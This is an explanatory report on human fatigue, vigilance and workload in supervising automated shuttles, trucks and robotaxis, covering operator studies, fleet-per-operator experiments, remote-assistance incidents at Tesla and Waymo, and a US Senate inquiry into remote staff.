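From August to October 2023, the operators wore Fitbits, wrist devices that estimate sleep from movement and heart rate. They rated their sleepiness before and after each shift. The researchers also entered the operators' sleep and working hours into a mathematical model that predicts sleepiness on the same scale as the operators' ratings.

| Measure | Warning level | How often |
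|---|---|---|
| Sleep before a shift | Under 6 hours | 27% |
| Fitbit sleep score | Under 60 out of 100 | 0.7% |
| KSS before a shift | 7 or above | 1.3% |
| KSS after a shift | 7 or above | 1.3% |
| Highest sleepiness the model predicted during a shift | Above 7 | 3.9% |

These percentages are consistent with a total of about 150 shifts, with about 42 short nights, six shifts above the model's threshold and two high self-ratings after work. The gap between 1% and 4% is therefore a difference of about four shifts.

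Operators rarely reported stress, and none rated it at 7 or above on a similar nine-point scale. Only one rating of fitness to drive was below 50%. Two operators reported drinking alcohol within 12 hours of a shift, on three occasions in all, but every pre-shift breath test was negative.

### Why the sleep and sleepiness results disagree

Operators slept less than six hours before more than a quarter of their shifts but almost never called themselves sleepy. This is partly because six hours is only a rough threshold. Someone who slept 5 hours 50 minutes and someone who slept three hours both count as short of sleep, but they will feel very different at work. The Fitbit may also have underestimated sleep on some nights.

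The timing of the ratings matters more. The operators rated themselves only before and after work, so an operator could become very sleepy at 3 p.m. and feel better by the end of the shift. The model estimated peak sleepiness during each shift, which averaged 5.0, while the operators' self-ratings after work averaged 3.2.

A diary from the 2021 study supports this explanation. For three days beforehand, operators recorded their peak sleepiness during each shift. These peaks averaged 5.6 and reached 8, although some shifts may have been on ordinary buses. The 1% figure for high self-ratings in 2023 therefore probably underestimates how often operators became sleepy at some point during a shift.

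Ahlström and colleagues cite strong evidence that people generally judge their own sleepiness well, and say that the mismatch needs more research. Having operators rate their sleepiness a few times during the shift, when the shuttle is already waiting at a stop, would do much to resolve it.

### A best-case scenario

Ahlström and colleagues describe their results as a "best-case scenario". The company had hand-picked the operators from its bus drivers for their good health and dedication, and it had sustainable schedules and an established approach to managing fatigue. A city that suddenly needs 200 operators can't be so selective, and may not treat them as well.

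Eight people are also too few to show how common a problem is. One of the eight was noticeably sleepy in 2021. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share of noticeably sleepy operators could be anywhere from under 1% to about half.

Both studies also involved a very slow vehicle. Low speed gives operators more time to react, but the frequent false stops keep them busier than a safety driver in a car that seldom makes a mistake. The low sleepiness in Linköping may not carry over to faster, more reliable vehicles.

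### Other buses and shuttles

Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, interviewed six bus drivers who supervised a faster vehicle, an automated minibus, in Oxfordshire, England, in 2023. The minibus ran first around a business park and then on public roads at up to 40 mph. The operators usually worked in pairs and swapped every two hours. They tried one-hour turns because the work felt intense at first, but went back to two hours within four days.

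All six operators said the work never bored them. They reported no trouble concentrating, and less tiredness than after an ordinary bus shift. They credited some of the difference to shorter turns, fewer passengers and not having to handle cash. Flower and colleagues did not record gaze or reaction times, and the operators' accounts may be too positive because they were proud of the project and keen to take part in its next stage.

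Frequent interventions probably helped to keep the operators alert. On the 12-minute business park circuit, three operators took over two to four times a lap, or every three to six minutes. On the longer route, one operator estimated taking over once or twice in a 40-minute round trip. Even that is far more often than a safety driver who waits hundreds of hours for a failure.

Frequent interventions can also wear people out. Fox and Martelaro (2025), in *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations*, observed shuttle attendants in several American cities. At one site with complex traffic and many interventions, attendants described the work as mentally and physically tiring. Their seats gave little lower-back support, the screen was at an awkward height, and they had to keep turning their bodies to see around the shuttle. If looking behind was as uncomfortable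 in Linköping, that might explain some of the missed looks.

### Truck drivers and their displays

Professional truck drivers also looked at a screen when the automation changed state. For *Driver Situation Awareness and Perceived Sleepiness during Truck Platoon Driving* (2021), Castritius, Schubert and colleagues fitted ten of them with eye-tracking glasses on a German motorway. The trucks travelled in pairs. The driver in front drove normally, and the truck behind followed automatically while its driver supervised.

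When the trucks uncoupled and the second driver had to take over, that driver looked at the display for 42% of the next 30 seconds, or nearly 13 seconds. The lead driver did so for about 40% of that time. If the two looked at their displays independently, both would be looking away from the road at the same time for about five of those 30 seconds. The real overlap is probably longer, since the same event prompted both to look. The researchers suggest projecting the information onto the windscreen.

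The drivers reported no more sleepiness when supervising than when driving alone, even though the trips started at about 6 p.m. and lasted two hours. Traffic and technical faults sometimes interrupted the automation, which may have helped the drivers stay alert, as the minibus's mistakes did in Oxfordshire.

### Waiting for the bus to correct itself

The British operators' growing trust may be a bigger danger than boredom. In the first weeks they took control "for every small reason", but by the second route they intervened much less. Intervening less was partly justified, because the minibus had improved and they knew how it behaved.

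One operator described the minibus mounting the kerb at a roundabout. He didn't take over immediately because it often drove close to the kerb and "usually corrects itself", although his trainer had taught operators to take control whenever they were in doubt. The operator had seen the problem, so measuring his gaze or sleepiness would not have identified him as inattentive. A company could find such cases by reviewing moments when an operator should have intervened but didn't, as well as actual interventions.

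## How many vehicles one remote supervisor can watch

The operators in Linköping and Oxfordshire each supervised one vehicle from inside it. Moving them to a control room would save little money unless each watched several vehicles. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that no jurisdiction required one remote operator per vehicle. It adds that developers may never choose that ratio, because its only cost advantage over a driver on board is cheaper, outsourced labour.

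### Five cars in Coventry

Estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12. They vary so much partly because most experiments combined two jobs, noticing that a vehicle needs help and giving that help. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University tested only the first job. Their 24 participants watched simulated cars drive around the Coventry area. When a car seemed to need help, they assigned it to an imaginary second operator and went back to watching.

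In the experiment described in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), each participant did four 15-minute trials, one each with three, five, seven and nine cars. Each car appeared as a video from a forward-facing camera, and all the videos shared one 50-inch screen. The cars often stopped at traffic lights, in congestion or to let passengers on and off, for about 20 seconds on average. About once every ten minutes, each car also made a longer stop, averaging 51 seconds, that the researchers had designed to prompt an intervention. For example, it stayed still after the light turned green, or stopped without giving a reason.

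The researchers measured how quickly and accurately participants responded, how hard they found the work and how well they understood what the cars were doing. Understanding was best with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. With three cars, some participants micromanaged, often misjudging ordinary stops and handing over cars that didn't need help.

The paper's abstract says that people could monitor nine cars for a short time without a significant drop in performance, but Coventry University's press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), says that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. The abstract is probably more reliable, though a test of 24 people could miss a modest drop.

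The press release also says that one person can safely monitor up to five cars, which goes further than the evidence. In the experiment, the cars that needed help had already stopped, and participants took an average of 13 seconds to respond. That delay hardly matters for a car stuck at a junction, but a car moving at 30 mph travels about 174 metres in 13 seconds. In Tempe, even an attentive driver would have had 4 seconds at most to start responding. Five is therefore a reasonable number for someone looking for stuck cars, but the experiment doesn't show that someone watching five cars could prevent a collision.

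### The missing amber border

Each video had a coloured border. Green meant that the car was not stopped, and red meant that it might be stuck. The border turned amber after a car had been still for 10 seconds, and participants had learned that this meant the stop was probably temporary. In each trial, the researchers left out the amber signal for one car's last stop.

Participants intervened more often without the amber border, whether or not the car needed help. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more of the cars that did. The researchers suggest that an unexplained stop makes people uneasy and that acting feels more responsible than waiting. The amber border seems to have reassured participants that the software had registered the stop.

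A simpler explanation may be that participants suspected a fault, since a stationary car with a green border contradicted what they had learned about the colours. Each person also saw only four of these stops, two that called for help and two that didn't, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Participants were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions were for cars picking up or dropping off passengers. Participants couldn't see how the boarding was going, and some suggested a camera inside the car or a message about the passengers' progress.

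The text message beside each video had the strongest influence on whether participants intervened. They intervened 92% of the time when it requested help and left the car alone 94% of the time when it didn't. Software could forward requests for help without anyone watching, so a human monitor is most useful when the car is stuck and the message doesn't mention it. The 94% figure doesn't measure how often participants caught such cars, because it combines them with ordinary stops.

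Bogg and Birrell recommend that the software send a reassuring message when the car is working as expected and no message when the software is uncertain. This should reduce unnecessary interventions. But the software may send the same message when it has misread a scene, and in the experiment reassurance also made people less likely to help cars that needed help.

### Ten trucks in Sweden

In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues, 2023), fifteen employees of the truck maker Scania, most of whom worked on automated vehicles or remote operation, each supervised ten simulated trucks running between two depots. They had to keep the trucks evenly spaced and respond to alerts. In one event, a bathtub blocked the road and the operator had to let the truck cross a lane marking. In another, the operator moved to a second desk with a steering wheel and drove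 the truck through a puddle.

Several participants said they could monitor ten trucks without difficulty if nothing else was going on, but they worried about problems with several trucks at once. Some missed alerts, even though each alert appeared in three places on the screen and came with a sound. They wanted the system to rank alerts so they would know when to drop one problem for another. Switching between monitoring and driving was easier than the researchers had expected.

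This doesn't show that ten vehicles is a workable number. The researchers didn't try other fleet sizes, and the participants gave an opinion after about an hour and a half. The Swedish session also had only five planned events, whereas someone watching five cars in Coventry faced about five difficult stops every ten minutes.

### Up to four requests at once

*Introducing ROADS* tested the other half of the job, responding to vehicles that have requested help. Its 23 participants, who had no experience of remote control, guided simulated cars through motorway road works by choosing from paths that the software suggested, placing points for the car to follow, or drawing the path with a mouse. All the requests in a trial arrived together, and participants had two minutes to deal with them.

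| Requests at once | Average workload rating (20-point scale) |
|---|---|
| One | 5.5 |
| Two | 7.8 |
| Three | 8.9 |
| Four | 9.5 |

The largest increase came with the second request, probably because participants now had to leave one car waiting while they helped another. Stopped cars also waited longer for attention as the number of requests grew.

The method of choosing a car's path mattered about as much as the number of cars. Average workload was 6.1 when participants chose a suggested path, 8.0 when they placed points and 9.7 when they drew the path. At the standard zoom level, a car needed at least three inputs with suggested paths, seven with points and ten with drawing. With four cars, participants missed far more requests when drawing paths than when using the other methods. A company could raise the number of vehicles per operator by making each request quicker to answer, though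 an operator who only picks from a list may accept a bad suggestion.

The simulation had no video delay, so the same job would be harder with real vehicles. The software could present seven requests at once, but pilot tests had shown that four were already very demanding.

### Too little to do and too much

A remote supervisor can experience both underload and overload in one shift because requests come irregularly. The supervisor may have nothing to do for an hour and then get three requests in a minute. Adding vehicles shortens the quiet periods but makes overlapping requests more common, so there may be no fleet size that avoids both problems.

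The best evidence on underload comes from simulated drones. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) describes a four-hour task that needed operators' input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Operators were distracted for almost half of the time. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* adds that each operator supervised four drones. The task required input for 5% of the time, but most operators spent 11% of the time on it. This extra activity looks a lot like the micromanagement of three cars in Coventry.

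Distraction didn't always lead to poor results. The second-best operator was distracted for almost a third of the experiment but, by checking the drones periodically, scored only 1% below the best. Cummings and colleagues suggest that people can manage boredom by switching attention efficiently. That could work for a remote assistant whose vehicles stop safely and wait, but it is much riskier for someone who must notice a moving vehicle's mistake, which may begin and end between checks.

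### When a second vehicle needs help

A simple calculation shows how quickly clashes become common. Suppose each of *n* vehicles needs help at random, once every *m* minutes on average, and the operator spends *t* minutes on each request. Then, while the operator is helping one vehicle:

chance that another needs help = 1 − exp(−(*n* − 1) × *t* ÷ *m*)

The table gives this chance for three request rates, with the total time the operator would spend helping vehicles in each hour.

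| Requests per vehicle | Time per request | Five vehicles | Twenty vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 10 minutes | 51 seconds | 29% (26 minutes of work an hour) | 80% (102 minutes) |
| One every 2 hours | 3 minutes | 10% (7.5 minutes) | 38% (30 minutes) |
| One every 397 hours | 5 minutes | 0.08% (4 seconds) | 0.4% (15 seconds) |

The top row is based on Coventry's rate of difficult stops and the assumption that the operator has to deal with each one for as long as it lasted. Twenty cars would then produce 102 minutes of work every hour, more than one person can do. The middle row is an illustration.

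The bottom row uses the figures in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns*, which took its rate from how often Waymo's automated driving system disengaged in California in 2018. At that rate, an operator with twenty vehicles would get one request about every 20 hours and would have almost nothing to do in between. Robotaxis may request advice much more often, since they can need it when a safety driver wouldn't have taken over.

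In the middle row, an operator with five vehicles would have a clash about once every four hours, and an operator with twenty would have nearly four an hour. Four times as many vehicles produce about 16 times as many clashes because there are more requests that can be interrupted and more vehicles that can interrupt each one. Some commercial models exceed 30 vehicles per operator, according to *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* At 30 vehicles, the chance of a second request during each job would be 52%.

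Supervisors miss far fewer requests when they share vehicles as a team. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) models a group of remote supervisors overseeing vehicles that merge onto a motorway. A merge can't wait, so a request fails if every supervisor is busy. With the middle row's rates, if four supervisors had five vehicles each, about 11% of requests would come while the assigned supervisor was busy. If they shared all twenty vehicles, only about 0.2% would come while all four were busy. But a supervisor who receives an unfamiliar vehicle must first work out what is happening around it, and the calculation leaves out that time.

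The calculation also assumes that vehicles need help independently of one another, but a flood or a network failure could affect many at once. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models remote support for driverless taxis whose requests come in groups, and looks for staffing levels that would meet demand 99.9% of the time. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns* estimates that 19,072 remote operators working shifts could support the whole United States in normal conditions. In an emergency, 147,000 vehicles might need a driver at the same time, which is nearly eight per operator even if all the operators were at work.

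### Eyes on which road?

A remote supervisor can look directly at only one video at a time. Even if the supervisor never looks away from the screen, each car therefore goes unwatched at least 80% of the time on average with five cars, and at least 95% with twenty. By comparison, the safety driver in Tempe looked down for about a third of her trip.

The two-second limit for off-road glances doesn't apply to remote supervision either. If the supervisor looks at each video in turn for 1.5 seconds, each car goes unseen between looks for 6 seconds when there are five cars and 28.5 seconds when there are twenty. At 30 mph, a car travels about 80 metres in 6 seconds. Peripheral vision can pick up a colour change in the border around a video, but probably not a child between parked cars in a small video.

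Eyes-off-road time can still show whether a remote supervisor is looking at a phone. To judge how well someone watches a fleet, a company would also need to measure how long each vehicle goes unchecked and how quickly the supervisor looks at the right video when something goes wrong. A supervisor can do well on both measures without looking straight ahead.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as moving from one video to another. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, recorded the gaze of people watching two robots, each with three camera views. The software normally counted a shift only if the gaze rested for at least a tenth of a second on both the old view and the new one. It distinguished shifts between views of the same robot from shifts between robots.

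Eye tracking can't show why someone looked away. A supervisor may look away from one car's video because another car has stopped on a level crossing or is passing a street festival, and the gaze record could be identical in both cases. Zhou and colleagues therefore replay some of the gaze shifts and ask the operators to explain them, though people may not remember their reasons accurately.

The gaze data in *Introducing ROADS* show how a layout can lead operators to overlook information. Participants looked mostly at the car they were guiding. When there were several requests, they spent more than a quarter of their looking time on a side panel, where they could watch a second car but not guide it. They hardly looked at the list of waiting requests. Participants had little reason to check the list because all the requests had arrived together, but in a real control room new ones would keep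 appearing there. A list probably needs a sound as well, though the missed alerts in the Swedish truck study suggest that a sound isn't always enough. Andersson and colleagues recommend alerts that the operator has to acknowledge.

### Monitoring the remote operator

Cameras that detect drowsy or distracted drivers could also monitor people in control rooms. Jonas Andersson and Mikael Söderman of RISE, a Swedish research institute, explored this idea in a project called REMOSAFE. They planned four half-day workshops, according to the project's page at SAFER, a Swedish traffic-safety research centre. The hosts included Smart Eye, which makes driver monitoring systems, and the automated-truck company Einride. The researchers also hoped that monitoring data would help companies plan shifts and decide how many staff they need.

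SAFER's *Final Report* concludes that companies could adapt in-car systems to detect fatigue and distraction in remote operators. But current systems can't distinguish harmful behaviour from deliberate strategies for staying focused. Someone who stands up and stretches, for example, may be trying to stay alert. A system might also have flagged the second-best drone operator, who did nearly as well as the best despite repeatedly looking away.

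REMOSAFE was a preliminary study based on workshops, so it doesn't show how accurate such a system would be in a control room. Eyelid measures should transfer fairly easily, since drooping eyelids mean much the same at a desk as in a car. Distraction is harder to detect because the system must identify which screen matters at each moment. A useful version would have to combine data on the operator's gaze with data from the vehicles.

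### No measurements of a full shift

Nobody seems to have published measurements of fatigue over a full shift of supervising road vehicles remotely. The trials in Coventry lasted 15 minutes each and the Swedish truck sessions about an hour and a half, by which time some participants were already bored. The longest tests of similar work appear to be four-hour sessions with drones and ships.

*Investigating the Impact of Day-Night Conditions and Time Progression* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested six male navigation students, who each remotely operated one simulated container ship for four hours in the morning and four in the evening. They rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale about every half hour, averaging 2.9 in the morning and 4.7 in the evening. Sleepiness peaked after about 1.5 hours in the morning and 2 hours in the evening, then stayed fairly steady.

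It would be risky to conclude that a tired remote supervisor gets no worse after two hours. Every half hour, the participants left the simulator for five minutes to take tests in another room, which may have refreshed them. The evening session also ended at 11 p.m., several hours before the body clock's low point.

Working remote drivers describe much more fatigue, although they steer one vehicle rather than supervise a fleet. *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, by Hardin, Salvini and colleagues, surveyed 16 of them at five companies and interviewed four. Of the 16, 69% found remote driving more stressful than being a safety driver on board, and none found it less stressful. Most worked six to eight hours a day, though not all of that was driving on public roads. They usually took a 10- to 15-minute break every hour, and most never drove for more than two hours at a time.

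The interviewed drivers said long sessions could cause headaches, eye strain and back pain. One felt physically exhausted after a six- or seven-hour day, even with breaks, and another recommended at most three two-hour sessions a day. But they said they never felt disengaged. Their problem is overload, so their experience may not apply to someone who watches twenty quiet vehicles. The two jobs may need different break rules, and a company whose staff do both would need to know how they divide each shift between them.

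A method used in air traffic control could supply the missing data. In *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue*, 17 working controllers did a brief vigilance task at several points during their day and night shifts. A remote-operations centre could test its supervisors the same way while colleagues cover their vehicles. It could also record how many vehicles each person had been watching and how many requests they had handled, to see whether quiet or busy shifts reduce vigilance more.

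## Robotaxi safety monitors and remote staff, 2025–2026

Tesla has put a safety driver or monitor in many of its robotaxis, and its remote staff can briefly drive them. Waymo's robotaxis carry only passengers, and its remote staff respond to the cars' requests for guidance but don't drive them. Neither company has published measurements of how alert these workers are, so the evidence comes from incidents and from what the companies told a US senator in 2026.

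### A safety driver apparently asleep in San Francisco

In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's robotaxis have a safety driver in the driver's seat who is responsible for the car throughout, as with any partial automation. In Austin, Texas, Tesla moved this person to the front passenger seat, where they have a control that stops the car.

In 2025 a San Francisco passenger posted a video of a safety driver who appeared to be asleep. Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi ‘safety driver’ caught sleeping on video* quotes the passenger as saying that the driver fell asleep at least three times during the ride and that the car's attention warning woke him each time. The passenger reported this through Tesla's app and offered the videos, but had not heard back after more than a week. Another user described a similar ride and thought it was the same driver.

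The video is good evidence that one paid driver was unfit to supervise during part of one ride. His head was down, so he wasn't watching the road, whether or not he was fully asleep. The video can't show the cause, which might have been lack of sleep, illness, a sedating medicine or a monotonous job. It also can't show how common the problem is, because passengers have little reason to post videos of drivers who are awake. The second report adds little if it concerns the same driver.

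The car's warning woke him, but only after his head had dropped. Electrek argues that it should have sounded sooner, and drowsiness systems tend to react late. If the passenger's account is right, the ride continued after both the first and second episodes, which is a bigger problem because an alert can wake a tired driver but can't make up for lost sleep. In Waymo's programme for test drivers, a clip like this would go to human raters, and a supervisor could end the shift. Tesla hasn't said publicly whether anyone was alerted in this case.

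### Three crashes under remote driving

Tesla's remote staff wait for requests from a car or its passengers. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Tesla wrote that the staff can also drive the car as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't exceed 10 mph.

Tesla has told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about three crashes that happened during remote driving. It kept the descriptions of the crashes confidential until May 2026. The details below come from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* and, for the January crash, from the federal record reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026).

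| | July 2025, Austin | January 2026, Austin | May 2026, Houston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for remote help | The automated driving system (ADS) wouldn't move forward | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | The car had stopped on a dead-end road |
| What the operator did | Accelerated, turned left and mounted the kerb | Drove straight ahead from a stop | Drove onto a grassy slope |
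| What the car hit | Metal fence | Construction barricade | Hidden tree stump |
| Speed | 8 mph | About 9 mph | 2 mph |

None of these accounts mentions fatigue, distraction or how long the operator had been working. The January record gives the time as 03:44 but doesn't specify a time zone. The crash happened near the body clock's low point if that is local time, but at 9:44 the previous evening in Austin if it is Coordinated Universal Time. The operator may also have been in Palo Alto, California, where Tesla has a second centre. The time alone is therefore not evidence of fatigue.

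The difficulty of remote driving is a more likely explanation. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 9 mph, a car travels 1.2 metres in that time. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its own delay is. A camera may also fail to show a stump in long grass, and a remote driver can't feel the wheels meet a kerb.

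These operators also start with little knowledge of the scene. According to Tesla's letter, they connect to a car only when its software assigns them a request. A remote driver takes over a car that is already stuck, often in an awkward place, and must start driving almost at once. Without the preparation time that Bainbridge's plant operators took, even an alert driver could easily make a mistake in that situation.

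The safety monitor's role in the Austin crashes is unclear. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel in both crashes, but the January record shows only that a monitor was present. Someone in the driver's seat could have driven the car, so a request for a remote driver makes more sense if the monitor was in the passenger seat. From there, the monitor could still have stopped the car, but may have relaxed once the remote driver took over. Laboratory research on pairs has found that people who share a monitoring job tend to check less.

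Three of Tesla's 22 ADS incident reports, or about 14%, involve remote driving. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the reports ended in a collision, which is because the reports cover only crashes. Tesla hasn't disclosed how often its staff drive remotely, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the crash rate is high.

### Waymo's assistance on request

In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The agents wait in a shared pool, and each request goes to someone who is free and certified for that kind of question. The ratio of about 43 vehicles per agent is far higher than the five to seven that people monitored best in Coventry, but it doesn't measure how many vehicles each agent watches.

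Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes how remote agents assist its automated driving system (ADS). When the ADS meets an ambiguous situation, it sends an agent a request and keeps control of the car. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. The ADS accepts or rejects the advice, and the agent becomes available for other requests. The exchange usually takes seconds, and in most cases the ADS resolves the question before the agent answers.

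Waymo won't disclose how many requests its cars send, but its other figures set an upper limit on how much help they can receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the fleet provides about 400,000 paid rides:

11,760 hours × 60 ÷ 400,000 rides ≈ 1.8 minutes per ride

Even if all 70 agents worked without a pause, they could give each ride less than two minutes of attention on average, so nobody could be continuously supervising most of these cars. The true average must be lower, since agents take breaks and some belong to a specialist team that deals with collisions, police and towing.

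Waymo argues that its agents are "not passively monitoring" vehicles for signs that they need help. This largely removes the problem of the vigilance decrement, because agents don't have to keep watching for hazards. But detecting when a car needs help then depends entirely on the software, which sends no request when it misinterprets a scene with high confidence.

Agents still have to pay attention to each question, and they can do that badly when tired, distracted or rushed. After hundreds of short questions, they may also start answering out of habit, particularly if nearly all the answers are the same.

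Remote staff may get harder questions as the software improves. Motional, another robotaxi developer, wrote in its letter to Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by 2026, because its cars had become better at avoiding them. As Bainbridge expected, people are left with the cases that engineers couldn't automate.

Waymo has never used remote driving, which Tesla allows as a last resort. Waymo does have a tool for moving a stopped car out of a lane on a high-speed road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

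### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The preliminary account by the NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives this sequence:

1. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
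2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, on the Waymo's side of the road.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

There was no crash. The ADS had stopped correctly, and it drove on after a person gave it the wrong answer.

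The agent's mistake looks like an error of judgement, though the agent may also have answered without looking carefully. It wasn't the kind of vigilance failure that affects people watching a screen where little happens, because the agent responded to the request. It was daylight and the weather was clear, but the cars driving past may have made the bus look inactive. Waymo measures its agents on speed as well as accuracy, which may encourage quick answers.

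The NTSB account doesn't cover what the agent saw, how long they took or how long they had been at work. It was 8:55 a.m. in Michigan, so an agent on the 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. shift, one of those Waymo described to Markey, would have been working for nearly four hours. That is long enough to get tired, but it isn't evidence that this agent was tired.

Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence might have contributed, but neither seems likely. The delay between Waymo's US centres and its cars is typically about 150 milliseconds, and the bus stood with its signals on long enough for several cars to pass. The agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines, not in Michigan.

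The case is more damaging to Waymo's claim that the ADS can reject bad advice. That protection should work fairly well when an agent suggests a path and the car's sensors detect a cyclist in it. Here the agent supplied a fact that the software could not determine with confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. If the ADS had detected with high confidence that the signals were on, it probably wouldn't have sent the question.

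A mistaken "No" to this question can send a car past children who are crossing the road, which is far worse than the delay of perhaps half a minute that follows a mistaken "Yes". Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. Both would see the same images, so they might make the same mistake, but a second answer should catch simple carelessness.

Most of Waymo's trouble with school buses may have little to do with its remote agents. The company recalled its software in December 2025 because it could cause cars to pass stopped buses, and told NHTSA it had finished updating the affected vehicles on 17 November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new query in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It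 Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Knowing how many of them followed an agent's answer would help distinguish software faults from bad advice.

### The San Francisco power cut

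On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's public utilities regulator that the cars then wait for an agent's answer, which normally comes promptly.

Traffic lights began to fail at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests rose far above normal, and agents took longer to respond. Some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

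Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, for a total of at least 53 hours. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the other cars. Emergency workers moved two cars. The count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic, so not every stop was due to a dark traffic signal or an agent's slow response.

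A simple model shows how a queue like this can block a city. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 500 cars each drive for two minutes between questions, each question takes 30 seconds to answer, and 70 agents work on nothing else. The agents can answer 140 questions a minute. At that rate:

cars driving = 140 × 2 = 280

cars with an agent = 70

cars waiting for an agent = 500 − 280 − 70 = 150

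About 150 cars would be stopped in the street at any moment, each waiting just over a minute, even with every agent alert and working at full speed. More breaks would lengthen the queue, and more careful answers probably would too.

The problem during the power cut was therefore mainly overload, because a single cause made many cars send the same request at once. The delay didn't make the cars drive dangerously, so Waymo can fairly say that they don't need an agent to avoid driving dangerously, but a car waiting in an intersection can still block a fire engine.

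Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when cars suddenly send more questions about dark traffic signals. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions. This is probably better than keeping hundreds of extra agents for rare blackouts, since they would have little to do the rest of the year.

### Judgement, overload or inattention?

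These incidents call for different remedies. A sleepy driver needs rest, an agent who misreads a scene needs better images or training, and an overloaded control room needs fewer requests or more staff. The table gives the most likely explanation for each case and the records that could confirm it.

| | Most likely problem | Evidence of fatigue or inattention | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
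| San Francisco safety driver | Sleepiness | Passenger's video and account | Hours worked, cabin video of the whole shift |
| Tesla's remote-driving crashes | Vehicle control or judgement | None published | Video delay, the operator's view and gaze |
| School bus in Austin | Judgement | None published | Images shown, time taken to answer |
| San Francisco power cut | Overload | None published | Requests per agent, errors by the hour |

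An overloaded or tired agent may hurry and make what looks like an error of judgement. Waymo logs every interaction and checks samples of its agents' answers, so it could probably separate the causes. If errors rise with the number of requests in the previous ten minutes, overload is the likely cause. If they rise with the time since the last break, or in the early morning, fatigue is more likely. If they cluster around one type of question, the company should first check the images and wording.

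### What Senator Markey's inquiry learned

Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote staff, and his office published its findings on 31 March. All seven refused to disclose how often these staff help their vehicles. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can calculate an error rate or judge whether they employ enough remote staff.

Markey's inquiry found that Waymo was the only company with remote staff abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence, not a US one. The inquiry also found that typical one-way delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Delay matters much less for remote assistance, such as help with a parked van, than for remote driving, where the car moves during the delay. Markey's office nevertheless treats it as a serious risk.

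Markey asked each company how many hours its remote staff work and how it manages fatigue and distraction, but none of the office's five findings concerns fatigue or attention. The companies' answers are in their letters. For example, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour day or night shifts at the truck company Aurora.

| | Shift length | Breaks | Fatigue measures |
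|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours | Lunch and other breaks, away from the desk | Training, a reporting system and time off for fatigue |
| May Mobility | 8¼ hours, including breaks | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Questions and a manager's check before each shift, monitoring during it |
| Motional | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Nuro | Not given | Not given | A fatigue programme, described only in general terms |
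| Tesla | 7½ hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | Software that detects inattention, and staff may stop if they report fatigue |
| Waymo | 9 hours in the examples given | Agents can log out when tired | A wellness programme that assesses mental overload |
| Zoox | Not given | "Regular breaks" and lunch | Supervisors monitor performance as it happens |

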